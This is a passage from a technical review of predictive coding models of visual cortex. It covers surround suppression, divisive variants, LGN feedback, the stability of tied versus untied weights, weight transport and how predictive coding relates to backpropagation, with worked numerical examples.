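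Rao and Ballard tried to fill the gap by citing a study of squirrel monkeys in which cooling V2 strongly affected cells in layer 6 of V1. Feedback from V2 might therefore reach the superficial layers through layer 6. But this argument combines results from two species, and the cat result is what we would expect if V1 produced endstopping by itself. Experiments that silence higher areas test the proposal more directly.

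Rao and Ballard accepted that lateral inhibition through the matrix M, which needs no higher area, might produce some of these effects. Zhu and Rozell later simulated a network with that kind of inhibition and a sparse penalty. It had a single level of value units, with no error units or higher area, yet some of these units were endstopped.

The three patches can also illustrate this mechanism if one V1 unit represents a short bar, (0, 1, 0), and another represents a long bar, (1, 1, 1). Their overlap is 1, so each inhibits the other with strength 1. Without a penalty, a bar in the middle patch alone gives the short-bar unit an activity of 1 and the long-bar unit 0. When the bar covers two patches, the best fit gives each unit 1/2. When it covers all three, the long-bar unit has an activity of 1, and its inhibition cancels all the input to the short-bar unit. The table gives each response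 as a percentage of its maximum.

| Patches filled by the bar | Error unit with feedback | Error unit without feedback | Short-bar unit with lateral inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The second and fourth columns are identical, so in this example no measurement of response against bar length could distinguish an error unit that receives feedback from a value unit that receives lateral inhibition.

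Zhu and Rozell found the same kind of competition in their full network. As a bar grew beyond a unit's receptive field, the excitation from the image levelled off, but inhibition from units with overlapping fields along the same line kept growing. With the same parameters, the network also reproduced suppression by matching surrounds and facilitation by crossed ones. Most of its units showed little surround suppression, as in recordings from cat V1.

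Facilitation was weaker than in macaques. At high contrast, the median response was 1.15 times the response to the centre alone, compared with 1.44 in the animals. Zhu and Rozell also could not test effects over long distances because the images were small. They do not claim to have found the actual circuit, and they caution that several arrangements of neurons can carry out the same computation.

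Feedback can also produce surround suppression without error units. Klavinskis-Whiting, King and Harper (2026), in *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction*, trained a network with backpropagation on natural movies. Its first group of units learned to predict the next frame, and each higher group learned to predict the future activity of the group below. The groups sent each other their activities instead of prediction errors. Removing the feedback lowered the median suppression index in the first group from 51.6 to 19.8.

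Feedback connections alone did not guarantee this result. Removing feedback from a similar network trained to reproduce its input made the first group's responses very weak. So if silencing V2 weakens surround suppression in V1, that would support a role for feedback but would not show that feedback carries predictions to error units.

### Dividing by the prediction

Michael Spratling's version of predictive coding keeps the error units but calculates each error as the input divided by its prediction. In the report's notation, with x for the input and y for the activities of the value units, its equations are

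```
e = x / (ε₂ + Uy)
y ← (ε₁ + y) × We
```

The division and the multiplication by (ε₁ + y) apply to each unit separately. The small constants ε₁ and ε₂ prevent division by zero and allow silent units to become active.

The earlier example had pixels (2, 1) and prediction weights (1, 1). If the error weights are (1/2, 1/2) and y starts at 1, the errors are 2 and 1. Their weighted sum is 1.5, so y becomes 1.5. The errors are then 1.33 and 0.67, which give a weighted sum of 1, so y stays at 1.5. In this scheme, a perfect prediction gives an error of 1 instead of 0, and activity never becomes negative.

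The error weights in this example are half the prediction weights. Spratling explains in *Predictive Coding as a Model of Cognition* that the two matrices are transposes of each other except for a scaling factor for each value unit. The divisive model therefore allows the two sets of weights to differ in strength but still requires their patterns to match.

Spratling replaced subtraction with division partly to avoid the 1999 network's negative activities and sensitivity to step size. He also doubts the network's wiring, because the cortical cells that send feedback are excitatory and only 10 to 20% of their connections end on inhibitory neurons. In his model, the division happens within each area, so the connections between areas can be excitatory in both directions.

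He also disputes that endstopped cells are error units. In his simulations, value units reproduced endstopping and many other V1 properties, and he reports that those other properties are inconsistent with error units. If he is right, the V1 cells that Rao and Ballard identified as error units are more likely to be value units.

Spratling (2011), in *A single functional model accounts for the distinct properties of suppression*, applied the divisive model to two kinds of suppression in V1. A surrounding grating reduces a cell's response by roughly the same proportion at every contrast of the central grating. When a second grating is laid across the central one, the cell needs a higher contrast to reach the same response. The model reproduced both effects. The first came entirely from inhibition within V1, while the second also required LGN responses that level off at high contrast.

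A linear subtractive network cannot produce the first pattern, in which the surround reduces strong responses by more than weak ones. In the three-patch example, if the centre has contrast c and both outer patches have contrast s, the middle error is 2(c − s)/3, so a fixed surround subtracts 2s/3 at every centre contrast. In a companion to their orientation paper, Cavanaugh, Bair and Movshon (2002) concluded that the surround in macaque V1 is best described as dividing the response. Rao and Ballard suggested that repeated subtraction among neighbouring units might have a net effect similar to division, and they used a nonlinear network for their own surround simulations, so this objection applies fully only to the linear version.

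The divisive simulations also weaken an argument based on timing. Rao and Ballard noted that some surround effects in alert monkeys appear only 80 to 100 milliseconds after the stimulus, and they took this delay as a sign of feedback. Spratling's V1 model has no higher area, but its surround suppression also started late, after 2.90 iterations, compared with 2.61 for the response to a new stimulus. In macaque recordings, the corresponding average delays were 61 and 52 milliseconds. Inhibition within V1 can start late because the inhibiting cells must first respond to the surround.

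These results don't prove that cortex uses division. Spratling set the 32 basic receptive fields of his V1 model by hand, although he cites later work in which the algorithm learned similar ones. His model also differs from the 1999 network in its wiring and in the units he recorded from, so its successes can't be attributed to division alone. Zhu and Rozell obtained many of the same effects with subtraction.

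*Cortical Surround Interactions and Perceptual Salience via Natural Scene Statistics* (Coen-Cagli, Dayan and Schwartz, 2012) starts from the same regularities in images and derives a form of division in which the surround influences the centre according to how strongly the two are statistically dependent. Models with different internal operations can therefore explain why V1 cells respond less to predictable surroundings.

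### Late predictions in the LGN

Ballard and Janneke Jehee extended the subtractive approach to the biphasic responses of LGN cells. The stimulus that many of these cells prefer reverses within a few tens of milliseconds, so a cell that first responds to light in the centre of its receptive field soon responds to dark there instead. The reversal is stronger in LGN cells than in the retinal cells that drive them.

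*Predictive Feedback Can Account for Biphasic Responses in the Lateral Geniculate Nucleus* (Jehee and Ballard, 2009) describes a model with 128 V1 units and separate LGN units for bright and dark input, so no activity had to be negative. Jehee and Ballard trained it on 10,000 patches from natural scenes. Instead of using the 1999 network's gradual descent, the model usually selects the V1 unit whose weights best match the input, subtracts that unit's prediction, and repeats the process on the remainder. Jehee and Ballard assumed each cycle takes about 20 milliseconds.

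They then showed the model random black-and-white patterns that changed every 20 milliseconds. A bright spot excites a bright-preferring LGN unit, and V1 sends back a prediction of brightness, which arrives after another pattern has replaced the first. If bright is 1 and dark is −1, the new pattern averages 0 at that spot, so subtracting the prediction of 1 leaves an average of −1. This negative error excites the dark-preferring unit. Removing feedback abolished this reversal from bright to dark when the input from the retina was not itself biphasic. With biphasic input, feedback made the reversal stronger, as in real LGN cells.

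Any circuit that subtracts a delayed copy of its input would produce this kind of reversal. Jehee and Ballard mention other proposed causes, including higher firing thresholds in the LGN and inhibition from a neighbouring part of the thalamus. They present their model as an explanation of the reversal's function, and expect the reversal to weaken in the LGN if cortical feedback is removed.

A second result depends more on how the feedback is arranged. Where a V1 unit preferred light, its feedback made the bright-preferring LGN units at that location less active and the dark-preferring ones more active, and it did the reverse where the unit preferred dark. Physiologists had recently recorded these effects. The model produces them because each V1 unit's feedback subtracts the same pattern of weights that excites the unit. A cortex with this arrangement would need feedback weights that roughly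 mirror the feedforward ones, though differences in strength would not change the signs of the effects.

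## Theory: what symmetric weights guarantee and what happens without them

Jehee and Ballard's LGN model required feedback weights to mirror the feedforward ones only roughly, whereas the 1999 inference equation multiplies the errors by exactly Uᵀ. The mathematics behind Uᵀ also shows how far the error weights W can differ from it before inference gives a worse answer or fails.

### Where the transpose comes from

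Suppose the activity of value unit j rises by a small amount δ. The prediction for pixel i rises by U_ij δ, so the error at that pixel, e_i, falls by U_ij δ, and its square changes by about −2 e_i U_ij δ. Over all pixels, the change is

```
change in |I − Ur|²  ≈  −2δ (U_1j e_1 + U_2j e_2 + ...)
```

The bracket is the dot product of column j of U, which is row j of Uᵀ, with the errors. Together the brackets form the vector Uᵀ(I − Ur), and changing each activity in proportion to its own bracket gives the steepest descent.

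In the report's first example, with prediction weights 1, 0, 2 and 3, Uᵀ gave the second unit twice the first unit's correction. Raising the first unit's activity by 0.01 lowers the sum of squared errors from 1 to 0.9801. Raising the second unit's activity by the same amount lowers it to 0.9613, about twice the reduction.

Rao and Ballard chose a squared-error energy and moved the activities down its gradient. The symmetric wiring, W = Uᵀ, follows from these choices and is not a separate assumption.

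### What tied weights guarantee

In the linear model without penalties or input from above, inference follows dr/dt = UᵀI − Mr, where M = UᵀU. M is symmetric, and for any activity pattern v, vᵀMv equals |Uv|², which can't be negative because it is a sum of squares.

The eigenvalues of M determine how the network settles. An eigenvector is a pattern that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Because M is symmetric, its eigenvalues are real, so the network's activity cannot circle the resting point. Because vᵀMv is never negative, no eigenvalue is negative, which rules out runaway growth. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ, the distance from the resting point shrinks as exp(−μt).

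For the weights 1, 0, 2 and 3, the eigenvalues of M are 13.32 and 0.68, so one combination of the two activities settles about twenty times faster than the other. The larger eigenvalue also limits the step size in a simulation to less than 2/13.32, or 0.15. This is why steps of 0.1 worked in the first example and a step of 0.5 made the error worse.

The activities stop changing when Uᵀ(I − Ur) = 0. No small change in any activity can then reduce the squared error, and in the linear model r is the least-squares solution. If two causes have identical pictures, M has an eigenvalue of zero and many values of r fit equally well, unless a penalty or a prediction from above makes one fit better than the others. With the tanh function, the energy still never rises, but the activities may stop at a minimum that isn't the lowest.

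Tied weights also help learning. Changing U shifts the settled activities, and the update at each synapse does not account for how that shift affects the energy. With tied weights, the activities settle at a minimum of the energy, where a small shift has almost no effect, so a small enough weight update lowers the settled energy. With untied weights, the activities can settle where the slope of the energy is not zero, and their shift may undo some of the improvement.

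### Replacing Uᵀ with another matrix

To see what depends on the match, replace Uᵀ by an arbitrary matrix W:

```
dr/dt = W(I − Ur) + c(r_td − r)
```

The constant c is the strength of the pull toward the prediction from above, relative to the weight on the image errors. It equals σ²/σ_td², which was 0.1 in the endstopping simulations. A squared penalty on activity adds a pull toward zero, which brought the combined strength of the two pulls to 1.1 in those simulations.

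If r_td stays fixed, setting dr/dt to zero gives the resting point r*:

```
(WU + c Id) r* = W I + c r_td
```

Here Id is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If d is the distance r − r*, subtracting the two equations leaves

```
dd/dt = −(WU + c Id) d
```

WU need not be symmetric, so it can have complex eigenvalues a + bi. The real part a sets how fast a deviation shrinks (or grows, if a is negative), and b sets how fast it circles. The pull from above adds c to every real part. Activities return to r* from every starting point exactly when all the eigenvalues of WU + c Id have positive real parts.

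Medical imaging uses the same equation. In computed tomography, a matrix predicts the X-ray measurements from an image of a slice through the body, and its transpose carries the errors back to correct the image. Software often computes the two operations with different fast approximations, so the second matrix is not quite the transpose of the first. *Fixing Nonconvergence of Algebraic Iterative Reconstruction with an Unmatched Backprojector* (Dong, Hansen and colleagues, 2019) gives the condition for this untied version to converge. When c = 0 and the image is updated in steps, every nonzero eigenvalue a + bi must have a positive real part, and the step size must be smaller than 2a/(a² + b²) for each of them.

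Some small cases with c = 0 show what can go wrong. The image is (2, 1) throughout.

| Prediction weights U | Error weights W | Eigenvalues of WU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1), tied | 2 | settles at r = 1.5, squared error 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | settles at r = 2, squared error 1 |
| (1, 1) | (−1, 0) | −1 | r grows without limit |
| 2 by 2 identity | quarter turn | i and −i | r circles for ever |

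With W = (1, 0), the error at the second pixel never reaches the value unit, so the unit's activity rises until the first pixel fits exactly, regardless of the error at the second. The activity settles at a stable value, but the squared error is double the minimum.

For any two positive error weights w₁ and w₂, the resting value is (2w₁ + w₂)/(w₁ + w₂), the average of the two pixels weighted by the error weights. W therefore acts like a set of precisions, and (1, 0) has the same effect as ignoring the second pixel. Rao deliberately ignored the pixels of an object in front of the scene in this way. A small mismatch adds very little squared error. For example, error weights of (1, 0.9) give r = 1.526 and a squared error of 0.501.

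With W = (−1, 0), the correction has the wrong sign. A prediction that is too low reduces the activity further, so the error grows and the activity falls faster. The equation becomes dr/dt = r − 2. Starting from zero, r reaches −3.4 after one unit of time and −38 after three. A resting point still exists at r = 2, but any deviation from it grows.

The last case has two causes, each predicting one pixel with weight 1. The error weights send each pixel's error to the wrong unit, with one sign reversed:

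```
W = | 0  −1 |
    | 1   0 |
```

This matrix rotates any pattern of errors by 90 degrees. The activities therefore move at right angles to the direction that would reduce the error. Starting from (0, 0), they circle the correct answer, (2, 1), at a constant distance, and the squared error stays at 5. In a computer simulation with steps of one half, the distance grows by about 12% with each step. In continuous time, a pull of c = 0.1 turns the circle into a spiral, and each turn is about 53% as wide as the one before.

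### How close the match has to be

In the last example, a turn of less than 90 degrees would have been harmless, because the activities would still spiral in to (2, 1), the same answer that tied weights give. Without top-down input, any stable error weights W give the same answer as tied weights when U is invertible, which means that there are as many causes as pixels and exactly one combination of causes fits each image. The activities stop changing when W(I − Ur) = 0. If W is stable, it is also invertible, so the only solution is I = Ur. The choice of stable error weights therefore affects only the route the activities take to this solution and how fast they reach it.

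When a perfect fit is impossible, W affects the solution. The level-1 modules of Rao and Ballard's endstopping network had 32 causes for 256 pixels, so errors usually remained, and W would have determined how the network traded one error against another. Level 2 had 128 causes for 96 activities, so there are usually many perfect fits, and without penalties W would influence which one the network found.

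Whether a mismatch threatens stability depends on how different the causes are. For the prediction weights 1, 0, 2 and 3, any single error weight can change by up to 0.82 in either direction without making inference unstable. The tolerance is much smaller when two causes have nearly the same picture. Suppose the pictures are (1, 1) and (1, 1.1), and the error weight from the second pixel to the first unit is 1.2 instead of 1. All the signs still match, but WU now has an eigenvalue of −0.002, so the correction points slightly the wrong way along the combination that distinguishes the two causes.

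In *GMRES Methods for Tomographic Reconstruction with an Unmatched Back Projector* (2021), Dong and colleagues report that common tomography packages "very often" violate the stability condition. They found eigenvalues with negative real parts in both small and large test problems, even though both matrices in each pair approximate the same physical process.

Dong and colleagues' remedy is to add a small pull toward zero, the c in the equation above with r_td = 0. A pull of 0.01 would stabilise the two similar causes. The pull in level 1 of Rao and Ballard's network totals 1.1, which would offset much larger mismatches, so that network probably didn't need an exact transpose to settle.

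But a strong pull can also stabilise a bad answer. With W = (−1, 0), c = 1.1 and a prediction from above of 1, the activity settles at −9, while tied weights would give 1.32. A stable network may therefore still have learned or inferred something badly wrong, and physiologists could not conclude from steady activity that the error weights were right.

Deep feedback control, a related type of network, also tolerates mismatched weights. It measures the error only at the output and sends it directly to every layer through separate weights. Fayyazi, Daruwalla and Javadzadeh (2026) note in *A Control-Theoretic Approximation to Predictive Coding Dynamics* that a wide range of fixed feedback weights generally works well enough for it, though their own version of predictive coding keeps the transpose.

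### Equal strength and opposite signs

The word "symmetric" has another meaning in the theory of neural networks. In a Hopfield network, a well-known model of memory, it means that if one neuron affects another with strength w, the second affects the first with the same strength, as *Competition, stability, and functionality in excitatory-inhibitory neural circuits* (2025) describes. The two connections either both excite or both inhibit.

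Michael Cohen and Stephen Grossberg proved in 1983 that a large class of networks with symmetric weights has a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never increases as the network's activity changes. *Tools for network dynamics* presents John Hopfield's 1984 energy function as a special case of theirs. But symmetric networks of two-state neurons can end up alternating between two patterns when all the neurons update at once, according to *Statistical Mechanics of Recurrent Neural Networks I. Statics*.

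In a predictive coding network with explicit error units, the two connections between a value unit and an error unit have the same strength but opposite signs. Karl Friston's *Hierarchical Models in the Brain* (2008) calls this an antisymmetry. A value unit inhibits the error units below it, because its prediction is subtracted from their input, and those error units excite the value unit. The downward connections are therefore −U and the upward connections are Uᵀ. Within a level, a value unit excites its own error unit and the error unit inhibits it.

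Both meanings of "symmetric" can apply to the same inference equation. If the linear model is rewritten without error units, its value units inhibit one another through M, which is symmetric in Hopfield's sense. So finding two cortical cells whose connections to each other have opposite signs would be evidence against a Hopfield network but not against tied weights.

Friston's paper also describes the activity of such a hierarchy as intrinsically stable because it suppresses prediction error. That description is justified when the weights are tied. The example with W = (−1, 0) also has error units, predictions and corrections, but its corrections increase the error.

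### Slow error units

So far the error units have responded instantly, but real neurons take time. If τ is the response time of the error units e, the linear network becomes

```
τ de/dt = (I − Ur) − e
  dr/dt = Uᵀ e
```

The resting point doesn't change, because when e stops changing it equals I − Ur again. Until then, the value units act on out-of-date errors. In the two-pixel example with U = (1, 1), τ = 1 and everything starting at zero, r overshoots to 1.96, falls back to 1.36 and then settles at 1.5 after smaller swings. In this network, r oscillates whenever τ is above 1/8, but with tied weights the oscillation always dies out, however slow the error units are.

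Bogacz (2017), in *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning*, simulated a nonlinear example in which an animal infers the size of a food item from the light it reflects. The brightness is the square of the size, plus noise. The animal observes a brightness of 2 and expects a size of 3, each with a variance of 1. When the errors were computed instantly, the estimate moved quickly to about 1.6. When the error units had their own dynamics, the estimate oscillated and took longer to reach the same value.

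Untied weights lose this protection. With slow error units, an eigenvalue a + bi is stable only if a is greater than τb². Tied weights have b = 0, so they meet this condition unless a is zero. In the example where each cause predicts one pixel, error weights that rotate the errors by 60 degrees are stable if the error units are instant. If the error units are as slow as the value units (τ = 1), the same weights make activity spiral outward, and only rotations below about 52 degrees are stable. A mismatch that is stable in the simplified equation could therefore cause instability in a circuit with realistic delays.

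When the error units are slow, they climb the function eᵀ(I − Ur) − |e|²/2 while the value units descend it. If the error units are fast enough to reach its maximum at each moment, the function reduces to half the squared error, which the value units then descend. *Minimax Dynamics of Optimally Balanced Spiking Networks of Excitatory and Inhibitory Neurons* (2020) describes spiking networks similarly. It argues that the activity of a network whose excitatory and inhibitory cells have opposite effects on each other can't come from minimising a single objective, and derives that activity from an objective that some variables minimise and others maximise.

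Local errors also help damp oscillations. Fayyazi and colleagues compared predictive coding with a simplified version in which the output error alone drove every hidden layer. In a linear network with two hidden layers, both versions reached the same resting point, but predictive coding had an extra damping term. This term can never be negative. In the report's notation it is UUᵀ, where U is the matrix of weights between the hidden layers. In networks of eight layers, the simplified version oscillated, and the two versions settled at different values.

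### The weight transport problem

The weight transport problem is the question of how one set of synapses in the brain could acquire the same strengths as another when neither set has access to the other's strengths. *Two Routes to Scalable Credit Assignment without Weight Symmetry* (2020) traces the problem to Grossberg in 1987 and Francis Crick in 1989, who both raised it as an objection to backpropagation. Akrout, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning without Weight Transport*, add that the problem arises whether the errors travel through separate neurons or back through the same ones, because the synapses in the two directions are physically distinct in both cases.

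Predictive coding uses the transpose in its local interactions, although some papers present it as a way round the problem. *Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks* (2026), for example, states that backpropagation needs exact transposes while predictive coding uses local interactions between neighbouring layers. Both claims are true, but they don't conflict, since an interaction can be local and still use the transpose.

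The confusion probably comes from what "local" means. Bogacz defines a computation as local if a neuron uses only the activities of its inputs and the weights of its own synapses, and he finds that the 1999 model fully satisfies this. A value unit meets this definition when it multiplies errors by its own synaptic weights, but the definition doesn't explain why those weights should equal the weights of synapses on other cells. Alonso and Neftci (2021), in *Tightening the Biological Constraints on Gradient-Based Predictive Coding*, treat the transpose in the activity equation as weight transport and replace it with a separate matrix. They point out that weight transport is also a problem for brain-like computer chips, which would have to store the weights twice and keep the copies synchronised.

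### Two synapses with the same update

Rao and Ballard had already offered a solution in their 1997 Kalman-filter paper, where the two directions had separate weight matrices with separate starting values. Both matrices learned from the same product of error and activity, and both decayed slightly at each update. With η for the learning rate and λ for the fraction lost to decay at each update, the rules are

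```
U  ←  U + η e rᵀ − λU
W  ←  W + η r eᵀ − λW
```

The learning term for W is the transpose of the one for U. Subtracting the transpose of the first line from the second removes the learning terms altogether:

```
W − Uᵀ  ←  (1 − λ)(W − Uᵀ)
```

The difference between the forward and backward weights shrinks by the same factor at every update, whatever the network is learning. With 1% decay per update, 37% of the difference remains after 100 updates and 0.7% after 500. Rao and Ballard credited the argument to Ronald Williams's 1985 work.

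For example, a network with prediction weights U = (1, 1) and error weights W = (1, 0) settles at r = 2 with errors (0, −1). With a learning rate of 0.1, the shared term subtracts 0.2 from the second weight in each matrix. With 1% decay as well, the second prediction weight falls from 1 to 0.79 and the second error weight from 0 to −0.2. The gap between them narrows from 1 to 0.99, entirely because of decay. Without decay the gap would stay at 1, but Alonso and Neftci note that rounding errors would eventually push the matrices apart.

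Kolen and Pollack (1994), in *Backpropagation without weight transport*, used the same principle in networks trained with backpropagation. They used a second set of weights to carry the errors backward. Trained in coordination with the first set and with the same decay, it became a copy of the first. Later papers usually call this method the Kolen–Pollack rule. Based on their results, Kolen and Pollack suggested that backpropagation needs "functional synchronization, and not weight synchronization", which fits the tolerance for mismatch described above.

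Akrout and colleagues objected that a brain can transport changes in weights no more easily than it can transport the weights themselves. Kolen and Pollack's diagram shows the change being computed in one place and sent to both synapses. Akrout and colleagues instead had each synapse compute the change itself from the activities of the cells on its two sides, which required adding connections that carry signals between the forward and backward pathways.

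A predictive coding network already has connections that would let its forward and backward weights change in tandem. A prediction synapse runs from a value unit to an error unit, and an error synapse runs from that error unit back to the same value unit, so both synapses have access to the activities of both units. Friston noticed this in 2008, and Alonso and Neftci make the same point about the Kolen–Pollack rule. The argument applies to circuits where the two kinds of unit connect directly. In the four populations of the 1999 paper, U and Uᵀ belong to separate feedback and feedforward cells, so the signals would have to reach those cells by some further route.

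The rule also requires both synapses to change by the same amount and decay at the same rate. If every error weight learns twice as fast as its counterpart, W converges to 2Uᵀ, which only changes the balance between the image and the prediction from above. If the ratio varies from synapse to synapse, the pattern of weights becomes distorted, which could make causes with similar pictures unstable. With 1% decay, independent noise in the paired updates would accumulate until the typical gap between the paired weights was about seven times the noise in a single update.

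The argument also covers only the weights' final values. Before the weights match, W may make activity diverge, and the errors and activities in the learning term then grow too. Strong decay of the activities would reduce this risk, as would starting the weights near zero in combination with a pull from above. Training experiments are needed to determine how well networks learn while their weights are still unmatched.

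Akrout and colleagues also describe a weight mirror, which does not need matched updates. The neurons of one layer fire independent random noise, which passes through the weights to the next layer. On average, the product of the sender's and receiver's activities is proportional to the weight between them, so a backward synapse that learns from this product acquires the right relative strength. The network has to stop its normal work during this process, perhaps during sleep. *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks* (2026) criticises both weight mirrors and the Kolen–Pollack rule for needing an extra process outside normal inference and learning. The criticism applies more to the mirror, because in predictive coding the Kolen–Pollack rule uses errors and activities that inference has already produced.

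Neither method explains how the paired connections came to exist. Liao, Ziyin and colleagues (2026), in *How Biological Synapses Self-Assemble Gradient Learning*, object that both build in a one-to-one correspondence between the two pathways from the start. In predictive coding, each value unit needs its own error unit, and every prediction connection needs a return connection between the same two cells. Liao and colleagues show that the Kolen–Pollack rule is a special case of their circuit in which the links between the pathways are fixed in one-to-one pairs. When those links are learned instead, the pathways become aligned from random initial connections. Their circuit still assumes two separate streams of neurons that can modulate but not drive each other.

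## Theory: when predictive coding learns as backpropagation does

A predictive coding network with tied weights can learn to classify images, and the errors it sends back through the transposed weights closely resemble the derivatives that backpropagation computes. In general the two don't match, and researchers disagree about whether the difference is a defect or an advantage.

### An image at one end and a label at the other

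To build a classifier, the trainer clamps the units at one end of the network to an image and the units at the other end to its label, for example a 1 for the correct digit and a 0 for the nine others. Only the hidden layers can change their activity. Predictions run from the image to the label, the opposite direction from the 1999 model.

Whittington and Bogacz (2017), in *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network*, use the example of a child learning the sounds of letters to reconcile this direction of prediction with cortex. The letter's shape reaches visual cortex and its sound reaches auditory cortex. Their network covers only the path from association areas down to auditory cortex, so the sound, which serves as the label, is itself a sensory signal, and predictions still run down the hierarchy.

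Let x_l be the activity of layer l, and let U_l hold the prediction weights from the layer before it. The function f now acts on each activity before the weights multiply it, and f′ is its slope. With every precision set to 1, the equations are

```
error:      e_l = x_l − U_l f(x_{l−1})
inference:  dx_l/dt = −e_l + f′(x_l) U_{l+1}ᵀ e_{l+1}
learning:   change in U_l  ∝  e_l f(x_{l−1})ᵀ
```

Before the label arrives, the output units are free. Every layer can match its prediction exactly, so all the errors fall to zero and the activities equal those of an ordinary network with the same weights. Clamping the label creates an error at the output, and the hidden layers start to move. They stop when dx_l/dt is zero, which means that

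```
e_l = f′(x_l) U_{l+1}ᵀ e_{l+1}
```

Each layer's error equals the next layer's error, passed back through the transposed weights and multiplied by the slope of the activation function. Backpropagation uses the same rule for its own error signals, δ:

```
δ_l = f′(y_l) U_{l+1}ᵀ δ_{l+1}
```

Here y_l is the activity in the forward pass, before the label has any influence. The two rules have the same form, but x_l differs from y_l because the label has moved the hidden activities. This changes the slopes and the activities that multiply the errors in the learning rule. It also shrinks the output error, since the last hidden layer has already moved to reduce it.

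### A chain with two weights

A simple example is a linear chain with one input unit, one hidden unit and one output unit. The input is 1, both weights are 1 and the target is 2. In the forward pass, the hidden activity and the output are both 1, so the output error is 1. Backpropagation increases each weight by 1 times the learning rate.

In the predictive coding network, the prediction for the hidden unit pulls its value toward 1, and the label pulls it toward 2. The value settles at 1.5, which leaves an error of 0.5 at each layer. The first weight changes in proportion to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the second in proportion to 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. These changes are smaller than backpropagation's, which a larger learning rate could offset, but they also differ in direction by about 11 degrees.

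A formula in *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz, 2026) explains both differences. In a linear network with one output, the settled energy equals the ordinary loss (half the squared output error) divided by a number s. With one hidden layer, s is 1 plus the sum of the squared output weights. In the chain, the loss is 0.5 and s is 2, so the energy is 0.25.

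Dividing by s halves both of backpropagation's changes, to 0.5. The second weight changes by an extra 0.25 because increasing it raises s, which lowers the energy even if the output does not improve. For example, doubling the second weight and halving the first leaves the output at 1 but cuts the energy from 0.25 to 0.1. A network whose labels are too noisy to fit could keep lowering its energy this way unless a penalty on large weights stopped it.

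### Small errors and noisy outputs

When the output is already correct, neither predictive coding nor backpropagation changes any weights. Whittington and Bogacz reasoned that when the output is nearly correct, the label hardly disturbs the hidden activities, so the two methods should change the weights similarly. With a target of 1.1, the chain's weights change in proportion to 0.05 and 0.0525, which is 1.4 degrees from the direction of backpropagation's change. In a nonlinear chain with one unit per layer, Whittington and Bogacz found that the angle between the two methods' changes fell toward zero near the weights that fitted all the training data.

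This condition guarantees less with several outputs than with one. With several outputs, s becomes a matrix that mixes the output errors with one another, however small they are, so small errors make both methods' weight changes small but not necessarily parallel.

Whittington and Bogacz also found a condition that doesn't depend on the size of the error. They raised the variance of the output layer, so that its error moved the hidden layers less. With an output variance of 100, the hidden unit in the chain settles at 1.0099. If the learning rate is 100 times larger to compensate, the weight changes are 0.99 and 1.00. However, they considered learning from such small error signals less biologically plausible.

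Predictive coding also learned to recognise handwritten digits without closely matching backpropagation. Whittington and Bogacz trained networks with two hidden layers of 600 units on MNIST, a standard set of digit images, using 20 steps in each inference phase for predictive coding. Backpropagation reached an error of 1.7 to 1.8% on images kept out of training, as did predictive coding with an output variance of either 1 or 100.

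### Fixed predictions and exact timing

*Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) extended the comparison from simple layered networks to almost any calculation that a program can differentiate, including ones that branch and rejoin. The result depends on the predictions between layers staying at their forward-pass values while the activities change, which Millidge (2023), in *Thoughts on future of PC*, calls the "fixed prediction assumption".

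In the chain, the output error then stays at 1 and the hidden unit settles at 2, which is 1 above its fixed prediction. The learning rule also uses the forward-pass activities, so both weights change in proportion to 1, as in backpropagation.

Millidge and colleagues used predictive coding to train convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, on three sets of colour images. They also trained one recurrent network to classify names and another to predict the next character in Shakespeare. Accuracy was almost the same as with backpropagation. But the networks needed 100 to 200 inference steps to settle, each of which took about as much computation as a full backward pass, and the convolutional networks took roughly 100 times as much computation as with backpropagation.

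Song, Lukasiewicz, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Can the Brain Do Backpropagation?*, matched backpropagation exactly by changing each layer's weights when the error first reaches that layer. Suppose inference in the chain proceeds in steps of size 1. When the label arrives, the output error is 1 and the hidden activity is still 1, so the second weight changes by 1 × 1. One step later, the hidden activity has risen to 2, its error is 1, and the first weight also changes by 1. The output error is 0 by then, so updating the second weight at this step would leave it unchanged.

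In the meta-review of *Can the Brain Do Backpropagation?* (2020), reviewers for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS agreed that the paper's algorithm was the first with local update rules to simulate backpropagation exactly. They also found it less plausible than ordinary predictive coding. The network has to receive the input alone and settle before the label arrives, and it must detect when a change in an error unit comes from feedback, which seems to need a global signal. The required step size of exactly 1 is also hard to reconcile with neurons, whose activity changes continuously.

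### Networks much wider than deep

Innocenti and colleagues found a condition that doesn't require changing ordinary inference. If many hidden units together correct the output, each unit's activity changes only slightly. Suppose the chain has 100 hidden units instead of one, each starting at activity 1, and the output is their average. With a target of 2, each hidden unit settles at about 1.01 and the output error is 0.99, close to the error of 1 that backpropagation uses. The output weights are all 0.01, so their squares add up to 0.01 and s is 1.01.

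Widening the network isn't enough by itself, because the most common way of setting initial weights would keep s near 2 at any width. With 100 hidden units, for example, the output weights would be around 0.1, so their squares would add up to about 1. Innocenti and colleagues therefore considered scaling schemes that keep activities and outputs stable as a network grows while still letting its hidden layers learn. They proved for linear networks that the schemes that do this are the same for predictive coding as for backpropagation. Under these schemes, the relative difference between the two methods' weight changes shrinks in proportion to depth divided by width. For very deep networks, the proof requires connections that let activity skip layers.

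The proof assumes that inference has fully settled. Innocenti and colleagues also tested nonlinear networks, including small transformers and a ten-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs. The weight changes pointed in almost the same direction as backpropagation's when the networks were much wider than deep and the activities seemed to have settled. Each network trained for only 100 steps, partly because the deepest ones needed up to 100,000 inference steps to settle. The experiments therefore show agreement early in training, but they don't show that a large network can train to completion this way.

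### What the exact versions give up

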